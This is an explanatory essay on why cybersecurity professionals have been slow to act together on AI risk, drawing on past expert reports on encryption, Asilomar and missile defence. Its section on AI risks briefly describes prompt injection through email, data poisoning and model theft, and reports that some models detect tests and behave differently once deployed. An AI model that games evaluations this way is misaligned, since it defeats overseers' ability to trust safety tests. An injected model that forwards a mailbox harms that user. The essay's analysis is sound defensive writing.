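# Why cybersecurity professionals have been slow to act together on AI risk, and who could lead them

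## Who cybersecurity professionals are, and what a collective response to AI risk would be

Cybersecurity professionals protect computers, networks and data from people who want to steal, alter or disable them. They have long experience in thinking about attackers and how systems fail, and some occasionally address the public as a group. Their most influential joint statements have been about encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can use it. From 1997 on, groups of experts published warnings about government plans for access to encrypted data. Cybersecurity professionals said little together about artificial intelligence (AI) until 2026, when several statements and briefings appeared within a few months.

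To judge whether the profession was slow and who could bring it together now, we need to know who belongs to it, what people mean by "AI risk", and what acting together would involve.

### Five groups, about five million people

Cybersecurity professionals are closer to five groups than to the single community outsiders tend to describe, though the groups read some of the same news.

Practitioners are the largest group. Employers pay them to defend, test or attack computer systems. They watch networks for intruders, set up firewalls, try to break into their own company's systems before attackers do, and clean up after a breach. The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's security.

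Independent hackers work for themselves, and in cybersecurity "hacker" is not an insult. They look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use, in other people's software and hardware. A hacker who finds one may write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, to prove that it is real. The maker then writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. Publishing a vulnerability before a patch exists gives attackers a head start, so the custom is to tell those who can fix the problem first and the public afterwards. This is called coordinated disclosure.

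Academic security researchers work at universities and publish under their own names. They include many cryptographers, who design and break the mathematics behind encryption, though other cryptographers work for companies or governments. Government defenders protect state networks and advise others on protecting theirs. In some countries they belong to an intelligence agency that also breaks into foreign systems. Vendors sell security products and services. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* counts 2,603 such firms operating in the UK, with the equivalent of 69,600 full-time staff.

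Nobody has a precise count of cybersecurity professionals worldwide. The latest estimate, in CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025), is 4.97 million people, within a range of 4.4 to 5.5 million. CompTIA, which trains and certifies IT workers, produced it with the labour-market firm Lightcast and a US government programme. It includes IT staff with significant security duties as well as security specialists. The top of the range matches the 5.5 million in *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) from ISC2, a membership association that certifies security professionals. Official counts for single countries, such as those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* and the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, are much lower.

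| Place | Association or industry estimate | Official count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World | 4.97 million (CompTIA, 2025); 5.5 million (ISC2, 2024) | – |
| United States | 1,298,804 (ISC2, 2024) | 192,900 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025) |
| United Kingdom | 349,360 (ISC2, 2024) | about 143,000 (UK government, 2024 data) |

ISC2's figure for the United States is nearly seven times the official one. Much of that gap arises because the official figure covers a single occupation and leaves out managers, engineers and consultants with other job titles. The British gap is harder to explain, because the official estimate, like ISC2's, covers people in security roles across the whole economy, yet it is still well under half of ISC2's. "About five million" is therefore a fair estimate of how many people do a good deal of security work, but it is probably too high for those who would call it their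 profession.

Most cybersecurity professionals protect the organisation that employs them. In ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), an online survey of 16,029 people, 62% were in-house security staff. IT services companies employed 22% of respondents, financial services 11%, government another 11% and the military 5%. Education and makers of security software and hardware each employed 3%, and about 2% of respondents worked alone. The association's online survey was not a random sample, but in official American figures computer services also ranked first, with 22% of analysts, and finance second, with 17%.

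British figures suggest that vendors might employ close to half the workforce, since security firms have 69,600 staff out of roughly 143,000. This share is higher than ISC2's, most likely because the British count of security firms includes consultancies and service providers, which ISC2 lists under other headings. University researchers are a very small share of the total on either count.

### Three risks under one name

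People use "AI security" and "AI risk" for at least three different things, and security professionals disagree over which of them deserves their attention.

One kind of AI risk is attackers using AI as a tool, against any computer system. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) mentions a cyber-espionage campaign that ran on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. It also mentions a ransomware operation, in which software locks a victim's files until the victim pays, that the security firm Sysdig documented as fully autonomous. Underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack takes, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Practitioners often face milder attacks. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 40% of respondents had experienced AI-assisted social engineering,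 which means tricking people rather than machines, within the past year.

Another is attacks on AI systems. Suppose a company's AI assistant reads incoming email, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. Security professionals call this prompt injection. Attackers can also poison the data from which a model learns, or steal the model itself; 11% of ISC2's respondents had encountered data poisoning and 9% model theft. Such attacks fit the profession's way of thinking well, because a security engineer can describe them in the same terms as threats to a bank. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) breaks them down into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability that lets the adversary in.

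The remaining risk is that an AI system may itself act against its developers' intentions, without any outside attacker. AAP reported from the same expert study that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a model may pass a safety test and then behave differently once customers have it. The extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control. ASIS International, an association of security practitioners, described this in its summary of the study as hypothesised and expensive to reverse. One defence is containment, which means technical limits on what an AI system can reach while people test or use it. The strictest kind is an air gap, the physical or complete logical separation of a system from the internet and all other outside networks.

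Lin, Sun and Shroff distinguish safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a line where noise may corrupt it. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation on what he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows there was an error. But an attacker, Eve, can change the message and replace the checksum with one that matches, so Bob's check finds nothing wrong. Because a defence against accidents can fail against someone who adapts to it, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key known only to her and Bob.

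By this definition, a model that pursues the wrong goal is a safety problem because nobody attacked anything, and Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives under safety. But a model that behaves differently when it is being tested defeats the test much as Eve defeats the checksum. The cause is a safety failure, but the defence has to come partly from security methods. This overlap is the best reason to involve security professionals in the third risk.

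Institutions distinguish AI safety from AI security in different ways. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) separates them by scope. It treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and their foreseeable misuse of it, and security as something that operates at boundaries set by a policy, often around one component. By that definition, most of what AI companies and lawmakers call "safety" is security. In 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned its focus to national security and crime. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, includes criminal hacking under "safety". It is least confusing to use "AI security" for protecting AI systems, and the organisations that use them, from attackers, and "AI safety" for preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from goals their developers never intended.

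The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft cybersecurity guidance on AI in December 2025 with three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. The draft has no separate focus area for AI systems that misbehave without an attacker.

### What experts can do together

A collective response is a public act by many experts together, and it can take four forms.

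The quickest collective response is a joint statement, a short text with many signatories. It shows politicians and journalists that people who normally argue with each other agree on something. In 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about frontier AI models, with a timeline of months. Scientists published their own letter that October. But a statement has little room for evidence, its wording has to suit the least convinced signatory, and it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

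A joint technical report has room for the evidence. It can explain how a proposal would work, where it would fail and what remains unknown, so opponents have to answer the argument rather than count the names behind it. The largest example on AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. Such a report takes months of work, and the field moves so fast that parts of it can be out of date when it is published. A report also can't make anyone follow its advice.

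In an operational coalition, organisations defend systems together by sharing data about attacks, searching for vulnerabilities and getting patches to the people who need them. Unlike a letter, a coalition can fix vulnerabilities directly. But it needs members with direct access to the systems, and those are mostly companies with a commercial stake. Coordinated disclosure also requires it to keep much of its work confidential until the flaws are fixed, so outsiders have trouble checking how well it is doing. A coalition is poorly suited to judging its own members, and they have less reason to stay once the emergency ends.

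A standing body has staff, a budget and a mandate that outlasts any one crisis. It can return to the same question every year, build expertise and earn enough trust for companies to give it confidential incident reports. But it takes a long time to set up and depends on whoever pays for it. The renaming of the British institute is a mild example, since the body survived but its government changed its purpose.

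An initiative's name does not reliably show what form it takes. ISC2 announced a Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition on October 20, 2026. Poireault (2026), in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, reported that it would bring together employers, CISOs, standards bodies and perhaps governments to produce toolkits for writing job descriptions and hiring people, the first by spring 2027 if all goes well. The coalition will not write standards, and its plan does not include sharing attack data or fixing software. It is therefore a project of a standing body, and a fairly modest one given that a majority of ISC2's members had told its chief executive they wanted the association to be bolder and more vocal on AI safety and security.

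### What a leader would need

A convening body is an organisation able to bring experts together and publish what they agree on. Government agencies, universities, learned societies, think tanks, practitioner associations, conferences and company coalitions could all claim the role. Five criteria separate them:

- Technical competence, in computer security and also in how current AI models behave. Plenty of people have one of the two.
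- Independence from those it would have to judge, above all the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models.
- Standing with the profession, so that practitioners would turn up, sign and act on the result.
- Access to models and to data about incidents, without which it can only comment on what others choose to publish.
- The capacity to act within days or weeks when something breaks, and still to exist five years later.

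Access and competence are hard to combine with independence. Developers own the models and hold the records of what went wrong with them. An outside group that relies on their goodwill gets access on their terms, and may lose it by publishing something unwelcome. Competence raises a similar problem, because many of the people who know the newest models best work for the companies that make them. A government can use legal powers to demand access, but it has interests of its own, especially where the agency that defends networks also carries out attacks.

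Wide consultation gives guidance more standing, but it takes time. ClearanceJobs' *NIST releases new AI cybersecurity framework* (2025) describes how NIST developed its draft guidance: a concept paper in February 2025, a workshop in April, a series of meetings over the summer and a preliminary draft in December, with more than 6,500 people contributing. Comments closed on January 30, 2026. NIST has since retitled the document the *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" is the US administration's new term for AI) and still lists its status as reviewing comments. Few security documents on AI have had broader participation, but the process is too slow for an emergency. An ad hoc group of a dozen friends can publish within days, but its members may have moved on by the next year.

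Good design can reduce some of these conflicts. For the *International AI Safety Report*, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but according to Bengio and colleagues, the experts who wrote it had "full discretion over the report's content". The governments' involvement gave the project authority. This arrangement helps a project stay independent and last, but does little to speed it up.

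Whether security professionals have been slow depends on whether they are compared with the cryptographers who warned about encryption, scientists in other fields who raised alarms about their own discoveries, AI researchers, or attackers. It also depends on whether the profession is taken to mean a few dozen professors or five million employees, and on which risk is being considered. Someone can be early to address attacks against AI systems, late to address attackers who use AI, and silent about AI systems that escape their developers' control, so no single date can describe the profession's response to AI.

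## Joint reports and letters on encryption, 1997 to 2025

In 1992, the American telephone company AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and scrambled calls so well that nobody could usefully tap them. The US government feared that criminals would buy it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly designed a replacement with a way in for wiretappers, and officials persuaded AT&T to build that instead, according to Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T when this happened. The dispute that followed over access to encryption keys led, a few years later, to the first of the profession's well-known joint reports.

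### How the Clipper chip worked

The replacement used the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. It relied on key escrow, an arrangement in which somebody other than the user keeps a copy of the key, the secret number that unscrambles a message. A tapped call would go as follows:

1. Every chip has its own permanent "unit key". Two escrow agencies each hold one share of a copy, and neither share is any use alone.
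2. When a call begins, the two telephones agree on a session key, which they use for that call only.
3. The caller's chip scrambles a copy of the session key with its unit key, then adds its serial number and a checksum. It scrambles the whole package again with a "family key" common to all the chips.
4. The chip sends this package, the Law Enforcement Access Field, ahead of the conversation. The chip at the other end refuses to unscramble anything until it has received a valid one.
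5. Police officers who tap the line record both the package and the conversation. They open the package with the family key and read the serial number.
6. They take the serial number and a court order to the two agencies, which hand over their shares. The shares combine into the unit key, which unlocks the session key, which unlocks the call.

Using the Clipper chip was voluntary, but US export controls gave companies a strong reason to adopt it. The law classed encryption with munitions, so a company needed a licence to sell a strong product abroad. Many manufacturers made only a weak version to sell both at home and abroad, as Jarvis and Martin explain in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. A company that used Clipper could export strong encryption freely.

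In 1994, Blaze found a way to use the strong encryption without giving the police access. The receiving chip didn't have the caller's unit key, so it could check the package only by its 16-bit checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A user could try made-up packages until one passed, after roughly that many attempts, and the police would recover nothing from it. The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page. Even so, the government kept promoting key escrow for years.

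### Eleven authors and a narrow charter

By 1996, officials were calling the policy "key recovery", and private companies could hold the keys instead of government agencies. That October, Vice President Al Gore offered to let firms temporarily export somewhat stronger encryption if they committed to building key recovery into future products. Jarvis and Martin report that eleven companies formed an alliance to develop the technology, and that its membership grew to more than fifty.

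In late January 1997, a group of cryptographers and computer scientists met at Sun Microsystems in Menlo Park, California, to work out what a key-recovery system would involve. On May 22, in *Risks of key recovery*, Blaze (1997) announced on a mailing list the preliminary findings of what he called an "ad-hoc group". The final version, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), followed on May 27. According to Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group in Washington, coordinated the work but did not fund it.

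There were eleven authors. Whitfield Diffie had co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secrets, and Ronald Rivest had co-invented RSA, a widely used version of it. Others worked for AT&T, Microsoft and Cambridge University. John Gilmore was an entrepreneur and civil libertarian. Jeffrey Schiller, who ran MIT's campus network, came closest to being a practitioner.

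Their charter limited them to studying the technical risks and costs of giving governments access to keys, and they chose "not to endorse, condemn, or draw conclusions about" any particular bill, regulation or product. They acknowledged that many people thought key recovery incompatible with a free society, but left that question to others. They also ignored the differences between competing designs and looked at what governments wanted from all of them, so nobody could answer the report just by proposing a new design.

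Governments wanted access without the user's knowledge, adoption by practically everyone, keys within two hours at any time of day, and access to live communications as well as stored files. Businesses wanted almost none of this. A firm might keep a spare key to its own archive, but hardly anyone needs to recover the key to a telephone call, because the two parties can agree on another if it is lost.

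Abelson and colleagues argued that these requirements would create risks in any system that met them. The most basic risk was a new path to the plaintext, the unscrambled message, which would be hidden by design and outside the user's control. Ordinary encryption can be designed without such a path. The requirements would also end forward secrecy, the practice of destroying each session key after use so that a thief who steals one key can't decrypt earlier calls, because somebody would have to keep the old keys, which could then be stolen.

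An employee of a key-holding company might also misuse legitimate access out of greed or conviction, or under blackmail, and the victim would not notice because the access was secret. The collected keys would be a new target, because breaking into one key-holder could expose everything a company had encrypted. That would justify a far more expensive attack than any single message would.

Their last argument was about scale. The group counted more than 800 encryption products and over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone, and expected hundreds of billions of session keys. For each request, a recovery centre would have to confirm the officer's identity, check the court order, find the right key, send it safely and keep a record, all within two hours. They concluded that building this securely was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". This was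 harder to dismiss than a claim that the government was incompetent, because eleven leading members of the profession were admitting that nobody in it, including themselves, could do the job.

The government dismissed the report anyway. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export rules, told Nextgov that it "sets up a lot of straw men". He expected a market-driven collection of smaller systems designed for electronic commerce. The second edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), replied that the risks came from the government's requirements and would arise in many small systems as well as in one large one. It added that nobody had published a substantive technical response in the year since the first edition.

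That reply answers Reinsch's objection, but the charter covered only the costs of key recovery, a weakness that no second edition could fix. Somebody who thinks wiretaps save many lives may accept a large cost. The group acknowledged this limit in 1998, when it left the market and policymakers to weigh the costs against the benefits.

### The group returns in 2015 and 2021

In 2014 and 2015, FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron called for guaranteed access to encrypted communications. All eleven people who wrote the 1997 report then joined four others to write *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). One of the four, Daniel Weitzner, had attended the 1997 meeting but had not co-written that report.

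This time the group had no detailed proposal to analyse, because Comey had asked for a "front door" and Cameron wanted warrants to reach every communication, but neither explained how it would work. The group therefore invented two scenarios, one for a worldwide messaging service and one for a locked smartphone, and tested them against the old arguments. They found the dangers greater than in 1997, because far more of daily life now depended on encryption. They also cited a real case in which Chinese agents had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets.

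Much of the 2015 report consists of questions for anyone who wanted such a law, including whether a British developer whose app has users in China must give the Chinese police access, and who pays if the mechanism leaks everybody's messages. Abelson and colleagues asked governments to publish concrete requirements, and wrote that until governments did so, legislators should "reject out of hand" any return to the policies of the 1990s. The 1997 report had avoided advice of that kind.

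By 2021, messaging services increasingly used end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message, so the company carrying it cannot. In August, Apple announced a way for iPhones to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its online storage, a technique called client-side scanning.

It relies on perceptual hashing, which reduces each picture to a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Child protection organisations hold lists of the fingerprints of known abuse images, and a match triggers an alert. Governments liked the idea because it seemed to leave encryption intact.

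All of the original eleven except Gilmore, along with four others including Susan Landau from the 2015 group, replied on October 15 with *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They argued that encrypting a message achieves little if software has already searched it. Only a policy decision would stop somebody from adding other material to the list, such as political images that a government dislikes. Offenders could alter pictures to escape detection, and anyone who broke into the scanner could use it to search the phone. The group acknowledged that Apple had put some of its best engineers on the problem and still failed to produce a trustworthy design. They also went further on policy than before, arguing that where the law forbids bulk interception of messages, it must also forbid bulk scanning.

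Apple later shelved the plan permanently, as 9to5Mac noted. The report had little to do with Apple's initial retreat, which had already happened by October. Individual researchers and civil liberties groups had published their criticisms in August, within days of the announcement.

### Hundreds of signatures against message scanning

Carmela Troncoso, one of the new authors in 2021, later helped organise a different kind of response, a letter from scientists. On May 11, 2022, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a regulation that would let national authorities compel online services to scan users' messages for child abuse material, even on end-to-end encrypted services. Critics call it "chat control". ARTICLE 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022) appeared the next day, but it came from organisations and companies as well as security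 experts. The scientists' letter did not appear until July 4, 2023.

More than 300 scientists from 32 countries signed the text at first, and over 450 had signed two weeks later, according to Troncoso and Preneel (2023), in *Commissioner Johansson's response to scientists' online privacy concerns goes after straw men*. The German site netzpolitik.org published the text in *Chatkontrolle ist der falsche Weg* and listed Rivest, Blaze, Schneier, Landau and Ross Anderson among the signatories.

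The letter's main technical point was that perceptual hashing is easy to fool. An offender can alter a picture slightly so that its fingerprint changes and it goes undetected. An attacker can also make an innocent picture whose fingerprint matches an illegal one, and use it to frame the recipient or flood the police with false reports. The signatories did not expect a reliable detection method that runs on users' devices within 10 to 20 years. They also did not believe that AI could recognise new abuse images, or grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. They recommended that the proposal "be not taken forward", a policy judgement that the 1997 charter would have ruled out.

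The letter's error estimates were its weakest part. The signatories predicted millions of errors a day from a single app, and hundreds of millions from scanning billions of items. In its *EU academic letter response*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reasonably asked what these figures rested on, since the signatories had complained that nobody had openly evaluated the technology. One error per thousand messages would give a million false alarms for every billion messages, so the lower figure is plausible even for a good detector. The higher one needs an error rate of at least a few per cent, and the letter gave no measurement to support that. The centre also pointed out that services had scanned for years with PhotoDNA, a hashing tool, without huge numbers of false alarms. But PhotoDNA detects known images, and the letter's predictions were mostly about detecting new images and grooming.

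Experts also signed on the other side. In *Notes to Editors*, Carr (2023) described gathering signatures for a letter that September. Its first signatory was Hany Farid, the Berkeley professor who was the key developer of PhotoDNA. Terre des Hommes' *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (September 2023) defended the proposal as largely a legal framework for what companies had done voluntarily since at least 2009. In *We Are Those Children*, the survivors' group Phoenix 11 objected that, as far as it could tell, nobody had consulted survivors about the scientists' letter.

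The scientists wrote again as the EU governments revised the text. TechCrunch's *EU plan to force messaging apps to scan for child sexual abuse* (2024) reported a letter from hundreds of experts on May 2, 2024. Best of AI's *EU plan to force messaging apps to scan for CSAM*, a summary of that article, puts the number of experts at 270. Another letter responded to a draft from August 2024, and CEPIS's *Open Letter Calls on Academics to Oppose EU's Proposed Child Sexual Abuse* urged researchers to sign it.

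The largest round came in September 2025, days before governments had to declare their positions on a new draft that would have made services scan images and links but not text. The reported number of signatures depends on the day they were counted. heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control* reports about 400 from 33 countries, Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* reports nearly 500 from 34, and TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors* (2025) reports more than 500. heise online called its figure the highest so far, but that became true only once the total passed 500.

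| Date of letter | What it answered | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | The Commission's original proposal | Over 300, then over 450 within two weeks |
| May 2024 | Governments' amendments | 270 |
| Later in 2024 | The August 2024 draft | – |
| September 2025 | The July 2025 draft, limited to images and links | About 400, rising to over 500 |
| November 2025 | A draft without compulsory scanning | 18 |

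By November 2025, Denmark, which was chairing the negotiations between governments, had removed compulsory scanning. heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* quotes the new clause, under which nothing in the regulation imposes "detection obligations on providers". Companies could still scan voluntarily, and could now scan text and video as well as images. Eighteen researchers, again including Troncoso, welcomed the removal but opposed the wider voluntary scanning and a new requirement for age checks on app stores and encrypted messengers.

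The proposed EU regulation had still not become law by February 2026. That month, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that compiles fingerprints of abuse images, joined 108 other groups in urging the EU to pass a strong version after nearly four years of debate.

### How much the experts changed

The experts appear to have won twice, when key escrow failed and when the EU governments' draft dropped compulsory scanning. Abelson and colleagues took some credit for the first in 2015, writing that the 1997 findings "helped policymakers decide against mandated exceptional access". In the same report, they also attributed the end of key escrow to industry pressure during the dotcom boom and political resistance from the European Union, among other causes.

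Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from the 1990s dispute, including officials, lobbyists and activists, and concluded that industry decided the outcome. American software companies, led by Microsoft, told the government that foreign customers would refuse products if it held a key to them. In May 1997, the month of the report, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it in October. After that, there was little hope of an international system that would have spared American companies this disadvantage.

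Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired President Clinton's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Reinsch, who had dismissed the report in 1997, also told the interviewers that fierce resistance from companies had been important. Jarvis and Martin judged that technical arguments had at most a minor effect, because officials cared less about whether key escrow created a weakness than about whether the weakness was worth accepting.

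Jim Dempsey, who joined CDT in 1997, disagreed. He told Jarvis and Martin that the report had "stopped the government from saying we know what we're doing". CDT coordinated the report, so he had an interest in saying this, but McConnell and Reinsch were also recalling events more than twenty years old. Richard George of the NSA gave most weight to court rulings that treated computer code as protected speech, and doubted that industry mattered much. Only a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached agreed to talk, so their findings are better evidence of what some insiders remember than of how much each cause mattered.

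Cost also worked against the government. According to Blaze, encryption was becoming software that cost almost nothing to add to a product, while Clipper required a special chip. He thought the market would have rejected key escrow even without his discovery, though the discovery might have hastened its end.

The experts are hard to separate from the companies. At least four of the eleven authors worked for AT&T, Microsoft or Sun, and Jarvis and Martin describe CDT as funded by industry. The report's chapter on costs supported the companies' case. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, told Jarvis and Martin that privacy groups were far weaker without Silicon Valley than with it. I suspect the same was true of cryptographers.

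In Europe, even more groups sided with the scientists. *Open letter* (2023), from the digital rights network EDRi, lists other criticism of the Commission's proposal from more than 133 civil society groups and industry bodies, the lawyers who advise the EU governments, the EU's data protection authority, a study for the European Parliament and the Commission's own Scrutiny Board. In January 2024, 18 European technology companies wrote to ministers, as Computer Weekly (2024) reported, and the messaging service Signal threatened to leave the EU. Governments failed to agree on a compromise in May 2025.

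The letters still probably mattered. Each time a new draft appeared, lawyers and politicians who opposed scanning could cite hundreds of specialists who said it would not work. But the experts played only a supporting role. They lacked the votes and money to stop either policy, and by the end of 2025 they had not stopped voluntary scanning or age checks, on which they had fewer allies.

### What made joint action possible

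These groups of experts repeatedly reached public agreement over 28 years, which is an achievement even when others decide the outcome. Agreement was easiest when they had a specific proposal to respond to. The 1997 group had the two-hour deadline in the government's export regulations, and the 2021 group had Apple's published design. In Europe, experts wrote another letter after each new draft. The 2015 group had only speeches to go on, and conceded that its report "ended with more questions than answers".

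The knowledge was also settled. Cryptographers had spent decades learning how keys leak and how small additions break secure systems, so the authors could apply what they already agreed on without new experiments. This let them work fairly quickly once they had met. The 1997 report took four months from the first meeting, though it came four years after Clipper, and the 2021 report took just over two months from Apple's announcement. Experts agreed less where knowledge was less settled. For example, Farid, an expert on image detection, supported the EU proposal.

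Every successful round was aimed at specific people who had a decision to make. In 1997, the Commerce Department was writing export rules and Congress was considering two bills to loosen them. The European letters went to the Parliament and to the governments in the Council, and the September 2025 letter arrived just before a deadline. Experts who know who will decide, and when, can write for those people and address the exact text under consideration.

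The charter let members of the group sign the same document without adopting each other's politics. Gilmore opposed government surveillance on principle, whereas a Microsoft employee might care mainly about exports. Later reports and letters made recommendations, so signers had to agree on some policy as well. The researchers who signed them already agreed on the policy, but anyone who shared their technical doubts and still wanted some form of scanning had no joint statement they could sign.

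Signatories also needed employers who would tolerate what they published or signed. When Blaze found the flaw in a system his own company was selling, some AT&T executives couldn't understand why he would publish it, but the managers of its research laboratory defended him. In 2025, the German research centre CISPA said its scientists were free to sign the letter, although the centre did not endorse its demands.

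## Other precedents: scientists' warnings and emergency coalitions

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists had to decide what to do about their own experiments, whereas the cryptographers who criticised key escrow were responding to somebody else's plan.

### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to carry new genes into mammalian cells. As a test, his group spliced three genes from the gut bacterium *E. coli* into the virus's DNA, creating what biologists call recombinant DNA. Several colleagues feared that bacteria carrying the virus's DNA might escape and give people cancer, so Berg put off his next experiments, as he recalled in an essay for *Nature*.

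Other scientists then learned to copy pieces of DNA from almost any organism inside bacteria, and the worry spread beyond one laboratory. Researchers raised it at a conference in the summer of 1973, and the president of the US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice. In April 1974, Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In an open letter published in *Science* that July, they asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the hazards. The letter's eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the copying technique. Many scientists protested, but they all observed the moratorium.

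The meeting took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the Academy sponsored it and that the National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation paid for it. The 155 participants included 51 from institutions outside the United States and 21 from the news media. Small groups had drafted working papers beforehand. The organisers wrote a provisional statement at the end of the third day, and in the final session the participants argued over each section and voted on amendments by a show of hands.

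They agreed that most of the research could resume under containment, meaning measures to keep organisms from escaping the laboratory. Under the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, researchers were to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment had four levels, from lab coats and a ban on eating to air locks, compulsory showers and treatment of all waste. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For example, putting random fragments of monkey DNA into bacteria required both these weakened bacteria and a third-level laboratory, because the fragments might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. A few experiments had to wait, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

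The statement was not binding, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned it into rules. An NIH advisory committee met immediately after the conference and recommended following the Asilomar principles until it could write more detailed guidelines. It then debated three drafts. On June 23, 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar, NIH (1976) announced guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and applied to its own laboratories and everyone who held its grants or contracts.

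Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their funding. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills in Congress that would have regulated the work, none of which passed. It also records the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's objection that NIH had a conflict of interest because it would be regulating research it paid for. His concern was reasonable, and NIH later added lay members to its committee, though only after the health secretary asked for them. The guidelines have lasted half a century, but in August 2026 NIH published a draft policy that would replace them, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

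Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, argued that the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm themselves, although this set back their own work somewhat, and had settled the matter before an entrenched opposition could form. He doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes such as embryonic stem cells, where people had money at stake or irreconcilable moral views. But money was already involved in gene cloning in 1974. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes early commercial interest in the technique, and Stanford applied for a patent on it that November, between the letter and the conference.

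The organisers also limited the agenda to the hazards of the experiments then being planned, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Critics have complained about these omissions ever since, but the narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, much as the cryptographers' limited charter did in 1997.

The moratorium may not have prevented any harm. By 2004, Berg could point to hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and he accepted that the colleagues who had seen no danger were right. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause their own work and agree on rules, but because the research may never have been dangerous, it is weak evidence that such rules prevent disasters.

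### Computer scientists and missile defence, 1985 to 1986

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as "Star Wars", was President Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Its software would have to combine reports from many sensors, tell warheads from decoys and aim the weapons, all within minutes. In May 1985, the Pentagon office in charge invited David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the computing problems. The panel had nine members, each paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985).

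Parnas resigned on June 28 and attached to his resignation eight short essays on why nobody could trust the software. He was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military, because he held a security clearance and had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* called his the first known resignation by a scientist the SDI office had hired.

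Parnas's *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twenty, an engineer can be fairly sure that it holds fifteen. Tests of a program don't give the same assurance, because a tiny change in input can send the program down a completely different path, and there are far too many paths to test them all. Programmers make large systems dependable by using them, watching them fail and repairing them, often for years.

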